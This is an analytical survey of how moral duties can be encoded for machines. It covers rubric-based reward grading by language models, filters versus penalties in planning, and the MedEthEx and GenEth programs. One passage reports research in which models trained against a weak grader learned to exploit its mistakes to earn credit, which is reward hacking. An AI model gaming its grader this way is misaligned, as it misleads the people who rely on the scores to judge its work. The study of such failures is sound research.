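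The training nevertheless worked well. Human raters found that the resulting chatbot avoided unsafe content 97.3 per cent of the time and needless refusals 97.0 per cent. A chatbot trained on human safety ratings scored 100 and 84.7 per cent on the same two measures. Training can tolerate an imperfect grader because it draws on thousands of judgements and many of the mistakes cancel out, but a checker that judges a single act has no other judgements to offset a mistake.

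### Checklists as rewards

The propositions in OpenAI's method come from one general policy. In more recent work, developers often write a separate checklist, or *rubric*, for each question the model has to answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

R = ( Σ_{w>0} wₖgₖ + Σ_{w<0} |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ) / Σ |wₖ|

Here gₖ is 1 if the grader decides that criterion k holds and 0 if not, and undesirable features have negative weights. For example, a medical answer might be graded on three criteria: it states the correct dose (weight 5), it mentions a drug interaction (weight 3), and it invents a source (weight −2). An answer that gives the correct dose, omits the interaction and invents no source scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

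Researchers have changed this design in several ways to reduce grading mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses ordinary code for criteria that code can check, and shows the language model only the context it needs for the rest. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives its grader written scoring guidelines, which brought the grader's scores closer to those of human annotators. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) adds "irrelevant" as a third answer, because a grader that had to answer "yes" or "no" gave unreliable results when the rule had nothing to do with the case, such as a rule about animal protection and a conversation about cybercrime. The score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". A checker needs a similar third answer, because a person who has promised nothing neither keeps nor breaks a duty to keep promises.

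A model trained on a grader's decisions will also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and compared its decisions with those of three stronger models. They took the criteria that the weak grader had newly begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three stronger models rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training, but with a better grader it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for studying this process with graders that have been given known biases.

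In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the grader wrongly credited criteria in three ways, each about equally often. It accepted part of a requirement as the whole, treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Such mistakes would also matter when judging whether someone has met a duty. If a rule requires a person to apologise and repair the damage, a grader that makes the first kind of mistake would pass someone who only apologised.

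A competent grader does not make up for an incomplete checklist. After a model was trained with the better grader, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of medical questions, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should include, and less than 9 per cent was for mistakes to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that people can list what a good answer contains more easily than all the ways it can go wrong. If so, a broad prohibition, such as the duty not to harm, will be hard to turn into a checklist.

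### Do graders agree with people?

On many criteria, language models agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators judged whether replies were examples of particular violations. They agreed with the model 86.7 per cent of the time and with each other 88.9 per cent. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89.3 per cent agreement between a model and human annotators on 664 checklist items.

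These percentages can mislead when violations are rare, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two raters each pass 95 per cent of acts and agree on 93 per cent of them. They would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent by chance, so κ is only about 0.26. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether chatbots comply with their developers' published rules, found low κ values for this reason. Its model graders still agreed with each human rater at least as well as the other human raters did. In *EUDAIMONIA*, κ was 0.71 between the model and people and 0.76 among people.

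Model graders can be too lenient or too strict. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, the model usually erred by accepting an answer that people rejected. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found models stricter than human experts, probably because the two treated partly satisfied criteria differently. Partial credit causes trouble in general. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement with people was about 20 percentage points higher when graders chose between two answers than when they chose among three. Some of that gap is expected because a third option gives people and models another way to disagree, but the result still favours true-or-false values at this stage.

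Agreement is weaker when the rules are broad. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models of the time checked 5,000 replies against OpenAI's published rules for its chatbots. One flagged 48.1 per cent of the replies, and the others flagged 35.5 and 36.5 per cent. More careful grading would not resolve most of the disagreements, because they came from different interpretations of a rule, such as whether deliberately giving only part of the facts breaks a requirement to be factual.

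### How errors accumulate

Even a small error rate becomes serious when a checker tests many duties. Suppose it tests an act against ten duties and flags the act if any test reports a violation. Each test gives a false alarm on 2 per cent of innocent acts, and the errors are independent. An innocent act passes one test with probability 0.98 and all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The checker therefore flags

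1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18 per cent of innocent acts. With 57 duties it would flag about 68 per cent. To keep the total at 2 per cent with ten duties, the designer would have to reduce the false alarm rate of each test to about 0.2 per cent.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a misleading description of an act can confuse several tests at once. The checker could wrongly flag anywhere from 2 per cent of innocent acts, if all ten tests fail on the same acts, to 20 per cent, if no two tests ever fail on the same act. For example, if a shared problem makes all ten tests wrongly flag 1 per cent of innocent acts, and independent errors account for the rest of each test's 2 per cent, the total is about 11 per cent.

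Correlated errors reduce the number of innocent people the checker accuses, but they make real violations easier to miss. Suppose a fraud breaks a duty not to lie and a duty not to steal, and the test for each duty misses 10 per cent of violations. Both tests miss the fraud 1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, and 10 per cent of the time if their errors coincide. Correlation also makes a second grader less useful. If two graders each have a 2 per cent false alarm rate, they both flag an innocent act 0.04 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but 2 per cent of the time when their errors are identical. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the better one, but in nearly the same proportions of each kind. This is a reason not to assume independence, though it does not prove that the graders failed on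 the same answers.

The calculation also assumes that a test works the same way however many other duties the checker has. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) show that this is false for language models that read all the rules at once. They gave six models 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI, and compared the models' judgements when given each rule alone with their judgements when given the full set. In one conversation, a chatbot tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules.

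For each model, between 65 and 79 per cent of the rules showed a statistically significant change of this kind, almost always towards leniency. As the set of rules grew, the overall verdict also conflicted more often with the separate verdicts, from roughly 10–30 per cent of conversations with two rules to 40–80 per cent with 57. Part of that increase may arise because each extra rule adds a separate test that could produce a false alarm, but this cannot explain why a model judges the same rule more leniently when other rules surround it. Liao and colleagues measured consistency, not correctness, so the lenient verdicts may sometimes be the better ones. Requiring the models to go through the rules one by one made three of them more consistent and two less so. Further training and clearer rules worked better.

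### Where the moral judgement happens

Once "this act is theft" is set to true in a program that forbids theft, the verdict follows in a single step. Somebody has already settled whatever people would argue about in Hal's case, and much the same is true of the library's data variable and Genet's text labels. In cases like these, the stored value only records a moral decision made elsewhere.

A narrower condition leaves less for the grader to judge. A grader needs no moral insight to see whether a reply contains an apology. But someone must first decide that a good refusal includes one and does not criticise the user, and Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have settled this before the technical work begins. Similarly, a designer could replace "steals" in Hal's case with "takes another person's property without permission", which almost any grader would mark "true". The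 rule's author must then make the moral decision in advance about whether to forbid everything that fits this description, even in an emergency. The checker contributes more when duties conflict or outcomes are uncertain, because the individual values do not determine the verdict in those cases.

A natural reply is that people also need this judgement to follow rules. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people and four language models about rules such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, which the owner introduced to prevent disturbance. The wording of the ban covers a well-behaved guide dog, which causes no disturbance, but not a squawking parrot, which does. The answers from both people and models reflected the rules' wording and purpose, including in examples the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended. A waiter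 enforcing the ban still has to decide whether it applies to the guide dog, but people don't conclude from this that the rule is useless.

The reply succeeds against the claim that an encoded duty is worthless because someone must interpret it, since written laws would be worthless for the same reason. But legal systems have ways of controlling interpretation, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the methods used to train AI systems have no equivalent of public review by an appeal court. Language models also vary less in their answers than people do. On Nunes and colleagues' examples, the typical spread of answers from two of the four models was about half that of the human participants. A guide dog owner turned away by one waiter may find another who lets the dog in, but if every restaurant used the same grader, a mistake about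 guide dogs would keep their owners out of all of them.

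## Duties as true-or-false values

Suppose someone has decided that taking Carla's insulin counts as theft. The simplest use a checker can make of that answer is to strike the act off Hal's list of options. The procedure has four steps:

1. The designer lists the *forbidden states*, which are values that particular variables must never take. Here there is only one: "Hal has taken property without permission" must not be true.
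2. The program follows each action through its possible courses of events and looks for a forbidden state.
3. It removes every action that leads to one.
4. It chooses among the remaining actions by some other standard, such as the chance of survival.

The third step is a *filter*, a rule that removes actions from the options before the program compares the rest. If Hal takes the insulin, the variable becomes true whatever happens afterwards, so the filter removes that action and leaves only waiting. The program therefore never compares the chances of survival under the two actions. Hal's chance of surviving two hours of waiting is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, whereas it would have been 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 with the insulin. On average, 1.5 of the two neighbours would survive if Hal took the insulin, against 1.16 if he waited and Carla was safe with her own supply.

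The fourth step matters only when several actions pass. Suppose Hal could also call an ambulance, which would give him a 0.5 chance of survival. Calling one breaks no ban, so the program compares 0.5 with 0.16 and chooses the ambulance.

The format that Kolker and colleagues use has no separate place for exceptions. To ban theft "except to save a life", the designer must create a new variable that is true only for thefts where no life is at stake, which hides the exception in the variable's definition.

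### A filter, an infinite penalty and a finite one

Many programs already choose actions by maximising a score, and it is tempting to add a duty by subtracting a penalty:

score = benefit − P × v

Here v is 1 if the action breaks the duty and 0 if it does not, and P is the penalty. If P is finite, breaking the duty scores higher whenever it gains more than P. Suppose P is 100 and each life saved is worth L points. Taking the insulin saves 0.34 more lives on average than waiting, so it gains 0.34L. If L is 200, the gain is 68 and Hal waits. Raising L to 300 makes the gain 102, so he takes the insulin, even though the rule against theft has not changed.

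A designer can raise the penalty. If no choice could gain more than 500 points, any penalty above 500 has the same effect as a filter, as long as some option breaks no duty and violations are certain. A merely possible violation lowers an option's expected score by only a fraction of the penalty. The designer also has to know the largest possible gain in advance, which is difficult when the machine makes long plans, because small gains add up.

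A penalty of minus infinity avoids this problem, since no finite benefit can make up for it. It brings a technical one instead. In standard computer arithmetic, infinity times zero has no value, so the formula above fails for *innocent* acts, where v is 0. Programmers can get round this by assigning the infinite penalty only when v is 1. A more serious difference from a filter appears when every option breaks a duty:

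| Situation | Filter | Minus infinity | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one option breaks no duty | Chooses among the innocent options | Chooses among the innocent options | Chooses a violation if it gains more than 100 |
| Every option breaks one duty | No options left | All options tie | The option with the greatest benefit wins |

An empty list is easy to detect, but a tie is not, because many programs break ties by choosing the first option listed. The machine's action would then depend on the order in which somebody happened to type the options.

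Kolker and colleagues keep forbidden states separate from utilities because a large enough positive utility could outweigh a negative one. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, go further and argue that in some cases no choice of utilities is adequate. They imagine a hospital robot beside a patient who needs resuscitation. The robot has enough power to resuscitate the patient but could not then reach its charging station, and other patients will probably need resuscitation later. If each rescue is worth 100 points and a recharged robot would carry out 1.8 rescues on average, leaving the patient scores 180 and staying scores 100. Raising the value of a rescue doesn't help, because it multiplies both scores by the same factor.

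Baum and colleagues think the robot ought to stay with the dying patient, and conclude that it needs explicit constraints that rule out some decisions and enforce others. They concede that not all ethicists would agree, so their main argument is that people who saw a robot turn away from a dying patient would not trust it again. This argument appeals to consequences, and a designer could try to score the loss of trust as well. They reply that present systems are not full moral agents able to take such effects into account, and that the public wants guarantees before a machine goes into use.

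### Filters as side constraints

Nozick treats rights as limits on action, which he calls *side constraints*. People may pursue any goals they like, but only through acts that respect the constraints. A filter has the same structure, since the program chooses the highest-scoring permitted act, and preventing violations elsewhere adds nothing to an act's score.

Whether a particular filter is a side constraint depends on its variable. Suppose burglars will rob two of Hal's neighbours tonight unless he takes Carla's ladder without asking. A designer could encode the ban on theft in any of these ways:

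- The variable "Hal has stolen" must not be true. The filter removes taking the ladder, and Hal leaves it alone.
- The variable "a theft has happened" must not be true. It will be true whatever Hal does, so the filter removes both options.
- Each theft, by anyone, costs 100 points. Taking the ladder costs 100 and leaving it costs 200, so Hal takes it.

Only the first is a side constraint. The last is Nozick's "utilitarianism of rights". The format makes this mistake easy because a forbidden state describes the world, while the duty concerns what a particular person does, so the designer has to specify that person in the variable.

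Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute or may be violated to avert a catastrophe. Some deontologists accept that they may be violated when the stakes pass a threshold, and on their view a finite penalty is not necessarily a mistake. But a designer who sets the penalty for stealing at 100 is making a moral claim about how much must be at stake before stealing is justified, and should be able to defend that number.

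### Testing a whole plan

A filter that looks at one action at a time can lead a machine into a position where every next action is forbidden. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, avoid this by testing a *policy*, which assigns an action to every situation the machine might meet. Their system solves the problem

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

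where V(π) is how well policy π does the machine's task and ρ(π) is true if the policy is moral. They keep the two apart because small changes to a reward can change a machine's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways, and because a single number would blend the task and the ethics without anyone deciding how to trade one for the other.

In the divine command version, the designer supplies a set of forbidden states. A policy is moral only if none of its actions has any chance of leading to one. To find the best such policy, the program works with μ(s, a), the expected number of times the machine does action a in situation s, with later occasions counting for less. If T(s, a, f) is the probability that the action leads to forbidden state f, the program requires

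T(s, a, f) × μ(s, a) = 0

for every situation, action and forbidden state. The product is zero if the action cannot lead to f or if the policy never uses it there. Since these equations are linear, standard optimisation methods can solve the whole problem.

The format preserves very little of the moral theory. On the npm page for *morality*, the code library that accompanies the system, an example shows a programmer creating a divine command theory by supplying the list `[0, 4, 10]`, the numbers of three forbidden states in a small grid. Genet's file for the same theory at least had labels such as `theft`, which a reader could recognise and dispute.

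The prima facie version assigns a penalty to each neglected duty and adds up the penalties expected under a policy. The policy is moral if the total is no greater than a tolerance, τ. For instance, with a penalty of 3 for careless driving and a tolerance of 9, a moral policy could include three careless episodes on average. The result is still true or false, but the use of penalties allows duties to be traded off against each other. In a virtue ethics version, the designer supplies examples of good conduct, and a policy is moral if each of its actions matches one of them.

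### What compliance costs

Svegliato and colleagues call the loss in task performance the *price of morality*. It is the largest difference, across all the situations the machine might be in, between the value of the best unrestricted policy and that of the best moral policy. In an early demonstration, *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020), a robot crosses a library under two prima facie duties, to be quiet and to respect people's personal space. The robot takes a longer route, and the price of morality is 15.2 per cent.

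The 2021 experiments use a simulated self-driving car that must cross a city quickly. It can drive 10 miles per hour below the speed limit, at the limit, or 10 above it, and each road has light or heavy pedestrian traffic. The price, as a percentage of the unrestricted policy's value, was as follows on three journeys:

| Version | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command: no speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
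| Divine command: also no driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue ethics: cautious examples | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |

The second and last rows are identical because the cautious examples show a car driving at the limit in light pedestrian traffic and below it in heavy traffic, which is also the fastest way to obey both bans. Two theories that disagree about *why* an act is right therefore impose the same restriction on speed. The performance loss rose to as much as 94.43 per cent when the examples also showed the car avoiding highways and crowded places.

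The prima facie rows raise a different doubt, about whether the program follows Ross's theory. The car has a duty of careful operation, which it neglects by speeding or by driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic, and a duty of smooth operation, which it neglects by driving slowly when pedestrian traffic is light. These duties never conflict, because the car can satisfy both by driving at the limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic. Yet with a tolerance of 9, the car sometimes speeds on the first road and drives at the limit there even when pedestrian traffic is heavy, using up its tolerance to arrive sooner. For Ross, a prima facie duty gives way only to a weightier duty, and getting to the office a little earlier is not obviously a duty. The program's tolerance is closer to an allowance for wrongdoing than to Ross's theory, although Svegliato and colleagues say that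 their versions are simplified and may miss nuances.

They also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make the car obey a set of requirements, once by changing its reward and once by filling in the prima facie format. Every policy built with the format was optimal and met the requirements, while most of those built by changing the reward were suboptimal or failed to meet the requirements. The format also took less time, an average of 24 minutes compared with 45. This supports keeping duties out of the reward, but the sample is tiny and the task suited the format. One requirement allowed certain kinds of fast driving "at most once in expectation", which is in effect a tolerance, so a plain ban would have been a fairer test of a true-or-false duty.

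### When every option breaks a duty

Suppose a care robot looks after Hal, who urgently needs insulin. The robot has two duties: not to take property without permission, and not to leave a patient without urgent treatment. Its only options are to take Carla's insulin without her permission or to wait. Taking it breaks the first duty and waiting breaks the second, so a filter that removes every option that breaks a duty removes both options.

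Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, define an ethical dilemma the same way, as a situation where any decision overrides one of the agent's principles. They also count doing nothing as a decision. This matters in practice because a robot that stops when its list is empty has in effect chosen to wait, and Hal will probably die.

Svegliato and colleagues call a system "unrealizable" if no policy satisfies its moral principle. They advise the developer to reconsider the system and, if it is safe, to change the model of the task or the ethical information. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021) regard this possibility as an advantage because it gives developers a chance to ask whether an autonomous machine is the right solution. They added versions based on the Golden Rule, act utilitarianism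 and John Rawls's veil of ignorance (the idea that people should choose as if they did not know their own position), and tested them on cars merging from two lanes into one. At each point, a car with right of way can let another car in or continue, and a car with no ethical restriction always continues.

The utilitarian version always produced a policy, because at least one action is always best or tied for best. The Golden Rule version forbids any action that makes another driver worse off by more than the tolerance. In a setting with an extra risk of accidents, it produced no policy when the tolerance was below 0.5. Nashed and colleagues count this as a success, because the program stopped when every action was too dangerous for somebody. But at 0.5 and above, the car always continued, as it would have with no ethics, so the duty didn't make the car drive differently at any tolerance. A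 developer who responds to an empty result by raising the tolerance until a policy appears could end up with a duty that has no effect.

Stopping to reconsider makes sense while a machine is still in the laboratory, but it doesn't help a robot already in Hal's kitchen. Designers have several ways to ensure that the robot still has an action available.

Planning ahead prevents some conflicts. A robot that tests whole policies might check Hal's supply each morning and so never face the choice. But someone must model the future in enough detail, and even a good plan cannot prevent every emergency, such as Hal losing his insulin through no fault of his own.

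Another repair is to rank the duties. The program goes through them from highest to lowest and removes the acts that break each one, unless that would leave no acts. If treating patients ranks above respecting property, the program removes waiting first, and the ban on theft then can't remove fetching the insulin, the only act left. Baum and colleagues put their principles into groups of equal rank and order the groups. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses a partial order, which can leave some pairs of reasons unranked. It uses this order, rather than the reward that trains the machine, to settle conflicts between obligations. It also proposes a separate "shield" to keep the machine within its moral constraints.

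Ranking requires the designer to settle conflicts in advance, and a fixed order doesn't account for how much is at stake. A robot that ranks treatment first would steal a car to fetch a bandage if it had no lawful way to get one. Two duties of equal rank can still together rule out every option. An exception, such as "do not take property unless a life depends on it", is more precise but settles only one conflict.

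The last resort is to refer the case to a person, as Rautenbach and Keet's design does. That person can weigh the details and make the judgement, but the machine still needs a default until they answer. With a 0.6 risk of death in the first hour, a slow answer could determine the outcome.

### One violation and a hundred

A true-or-false value cannot record quantity. If a robot could get insulin only by breaking into one house or by breaking into a hundred, "commits burglary" would be true of both plans. A filter that rejects burglary would remove both. If a higher-ranked duty to save Hal's life overrides the filter, the program cannot use this value to choose the single burglary over the hundred.

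A true-or-false variable such as "Hal has stolen" stays true after the first theft, which causes errors when the checker judges his later actions. If the checker tests for forbidden states, it will flag everything Hal does for the rest of his life, including harmless acts such as making tea. If it tests only for *changes* into a forbidden state, it will miss his second theft, because the variable is already true.

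Designers can use a separate variable for each occasion or victim, such as "has stolen from Carla on Tuesday", so that the checker can tell a new theft from an old one. However, they have to list the possible victims and occasions beforehand. The checker can also count the thefts, but a count treats a stolen pencil the same as a stolen car. Giving each violation a number for its severity would distinguish the two, but the designer would have to choose the numbers.

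### Permitted or required?

If waiting passes the test for theft, this shows only that waiting is not theft, not that Hal must wait. An act is required if every alternative is forbidden, so a program can infer that Hal must wait in the original case, where waiting is the only act that passes. If Hal can also call an ambulance, both acts pass and neither is required.

The inference therefore depends on a complete list of options. If the designer forgot about the ambulance, the checker would report that Hal has a duty to sit and wait, when his only duty was not to steal.

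Some designs give each act a more detailed value than pass or fail. Bonnemains and colleagues rate a decision as good, neutral, bad or undetermined, and their final verdict can be acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined. These ratings distinguish helping a neighbour from whistling, whereas both would simply pass under a true-or-false value. But somebody has to assign the ratings, and Bonnemains and colleagues admit that they depend on context, since denouncing a criminal is different from denouncing someone in 1945. The distinction between good and neutral can also be lost when the rules are applied, because the first rule in their version of the doctrine of double effect accepts both. A good act is also not necessarily required, since an expensive present may be good without being anybody's duty.

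A more direct repair is to forbid the omission. If the robot must warn Carla that her insulin is gone, the designer can make "Carla has not been warned" a forbidden state. That state holds from the moment the insulin leaves her house, before the robot could have warned her, so the duty also needs a deadline. Such duties also make conflicts more likely. A machine can usually obey any number of prohibitions at once by staying where it is, but it cannot warn Carla in person while giving Hal his injection.

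## Duties as numbers

Duty scores can record how seriously an act violates a duty, and also how far it fulfils one. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, developed the best-known programs that use such scores. They agree with Ross that several duties can bear on one choice, but they want a definite procedure for resolving conflicts between them. They argue that relying on intuition to settle these conflicts lets people rationalise whatever they already wanted to do.

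### A patient refuses treatment

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that gives advice on one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties apply: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is reasonably free of outside pressure and of inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

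Each option gets a whole number for each duty:

| Score | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Will probably prevent severe harm | Will probably improve the patient's life significantly | Follows the patient's wishes; the worker thinks the refusal fully autonomous |
| +1 | Will probably prevent some harm | Will probably improve it somewhat | Follows the patient's wishes; the worker thinks the refusal not fully autonomous |
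| 0 | Neither causes nor prevents harm | Neither option will improve it | Not used |
| −1 | Will probably lead to some preventable harm | The other option would have improved it somewhat | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | Will probably lead to severe preventable harm | The other option would have improved it significantly | Not used |

The negative beneficence scores describe what the *other* option would have achieved. An act therefore has no fixed score, and a designer who added a third option would have to rescore the first two.

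Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, work through the case of a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The drug would probably prevent complications, which are unlikely to be severe, and the patient understands this. The scores are:

| | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
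| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Difference | +3 | −2 | −2 |

Medical ethicists would say that the doctor should accept the refusal. Adding up the scores gives the opposite answer, since accepting totals 0 and trying again totals +1. MedEthEx doesn't add them up. It subtracts one option's scores from the other's, duty by duty, and checks the differences against a principle that it has learned from examples. One option is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

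- its autonomy score is higher by 3 or more;
- its non-maleficence score is lower by no more than 1, its beneficence score by no more than 3 and its autonomy score by no more than 1;
- its non-maleficence score is higher by 1 or more, and its autonomy score is lower by no more than 2;
- its beneficence score is higher by 3 or more, and its autonomy score is lower by no more than 2.

Accepting the refusal meets the first condition. Trying again meets none of them, because it scores 3 lower on autonomy. Together, the conditions mean that the worker should challenge a patient's refusal only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

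A second program, EthEl, applies the same principle to the care of elderly people. It decides when to remind a patient to take medicine, and when a refusal is serious enough to report to a supervisor. It reports such a refusal instead of trying again. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to develop, and EthEl adjusts the scores as time passes.

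### How the program finds a principle

The learning method is *inductive logic programming*, which looks for logical rules that fit a set of positive examples and exclude a set of negative ones. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, turned it into a general tool with which ethicists can develop a principle for any type of dilemma. The program stores a principle as one or more lists of minimum differences, and works as follows:

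1. It starts with the lowest possible minimums, so that every option counts as preferable to every other.
2. An ethicist enters a case, the scores and the right answer. The program adds the same case with the options reversed, as an example of a wrong answer.
3. It raises the minimums until no wrong answer satisfies them.
4. If a right answer no longer satisfies them either, the program adds another list to cover it.

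One example is a car that can take control from its driver. Three duties apply at first: to prevent collisions, to stay in lane and to respect the driver's autonomy. In the first case, the driver steers around an object into a clear lane, and the car should not take control. Not taking control scores 2 higher than taking control on autonomy and the same on the other two duties, so the difference is (0, 0, 2) and the reversed case is (0, 0, −2). Raising the minimum for autonomy from −2 to −1 excludes the reversed case, and the program stops.

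In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane for no visible reason, and the car should take control. The difference is (0, 2, −2), which the first principle would exclude. The program therefore ends up with two lists of conditions, and an option is preferable if it meets either list. One requires it to score at least 1 more on staying in lane. The other requires it to score no more than 1 worse on both staying in lane and autonomy.

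Sometimes two cases have identical scores but the ethicists give them different answers. In GenEth, this means that something is missing, so the ethicist must either add a duty or widen the range of scores. For example, a driver starts to brake for a bale of hay, but the vehicle close behind would then hit the car. Describing this case requires scores of −2 and +2 for preventing harm to people, where −1 and +1 had been enough before. Widening the scale only when a case requires it is more disciplined than choosing an arbitrary number of levels, such as ten, at the outset.

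The learner keeps the minimums as low as the examples allow, which can give strange results in new cases. The driving principle that GenEth learned from six cases makes an option preferable if it scores at least 1 more than the alternative on either staying in lane or preventing harm to people, whatever its other scores are. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would steer the car back. Taking control scores higher on staying in lane and leaving the driver alone scores higher on preventing harm, so each option counts as preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle. Someone would have to think of this case and add it to correct the mistake.

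### How well the principles did

MedEthEx's dilemma has only 18 possible versions, which combine three levels of harm, three levels of benefit, and a refusal that is or is not fully autonomous. The program learned from four of them and their reversals, and its principle gave the right answer in the other 14. Anderson and colleagues took both the training answers and the answers used to check the other 14 from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their own team. The result shows that four answers were enough to reconstruct a simple rule behind the other 14, but it gives no independent evidence that the rule is correct.

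The test of GenEth had 28 questions from four areas: medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all of them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the program's. No question had a majority against the program. However, 60 per cent of the questions came from the training cases, and the driving questions were the six training cases plus two new ones. One of the ethicists also belonged to the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, 95 of 112 answers (85 per cent) matched.

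Refusals of treatment produced the most disagreement. Anderson and Anderson suggest that machines are less likely to work in such a sensitive area anyway, and that rewording the questions would improve the score. Both may be true, but they had developed the method in this area and expected the most consensus there.

### Why the scale matters

Since higher scores are better, the levels in these programs have a clear order. Adding them up requires more than an order. Suppose an act slightly violates two duties and strongly fulfils a third. The total depends on which numbers stand for "slight" and "strong":

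| Slight | Strong | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 − 1 + 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −3 − 3 + 4 = −2 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 − 1 + 3 = +1 |

The same act comes out as neutral, bad or good depending on the scale, although all three scales put "strong" above "slight". A designer who has only asked experts to sort violations into slight and serious has no basis for choosing between the scales. To justify one, the designer would also have to ask about exchange rates, such as how many slight violations would be as bad as one serious violation.

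Giving the duties different weights does not remove the problem. Anderson and Anderson report that they had formally proved that weights could not capture the relationships between the duties. The four training cases for MedEthEx are enough to show why. Let n, b and a be the weights for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. For a weighted sum to give the right answers, each of these must be true:

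| Case | Right answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds | Accept | 3a > 4n + 4b |
| A patient believes false rumours about a drug that only eases symptoms | Accept | 2a > 2b |
| A patient with incurable cancer refuses life-prolonging chemotherapy, wrongly convinced that the cancer has gone | Try again | 2n + 2b > 2a |
| A patient depressed by a large facial growth refuses safe surgery to remove it | Try again | 4b > 2a |

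The second and fourth requirements mean that a is greater than b but less than 2b, so both must be positive. Doubling the third gives 4n + 4b > 4a. Together with the first, this means that 3a > 4a, so a must be negative. No set of weights meets all four requirements. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* therefore wrongly describes MedEthEx and EthEl as programs that choose the option with the greatest weighted sum.

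The proof depends on the labels, though. If we relabel the top level of respect for autonomy as +9 instead of +2 and keep every other score, the order of the levels doesn't change, but weights of 1.5 for non-maleficence, 0.75 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy now give the right answer in all 18 versions of the dilemma. In the first training case, for example, accepting gains 10 points for autonomy and loses 6 for non-maleficence and 3 for beneficence. Anderson and colleagues never claim to have measured the distance between +1 and +2, so they have no more reason to use +2 than +9.

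MedEthEx's own principle is less sensitive to the labels. Within its 18 cases, each difference in score corresponds to exactly one situation, so the numbers serve only as names. If +2 were changed to +9, the first minimum would change from 3 to 10, and every verdict would stay the same. The labels would matter if the program compared a wider range of acts. The principle would then treat a rise from −1 to +1 as equal to a rise from 0 to +2, because both are differences of 2, even if ethicists disagreed.

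### Hooker and Kim's objections

Hooker and Kim, who instead derive duties from the consistency of an agent's reasons, think the Andersons' method relies too much on intuition. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details influenced people's intuitions, and argue that professional ethicists are not much more reliable than anyone else. They acknowledge that their evidence about ethicists is indirect, because it concerns how well ethicists live up to their own beliefs. They add that the method doesn't help where ethicists disagree. The Andersons answer that machines should not act in such cases, but sometimes a machine has to choose, and doing nothing is one of the choices.

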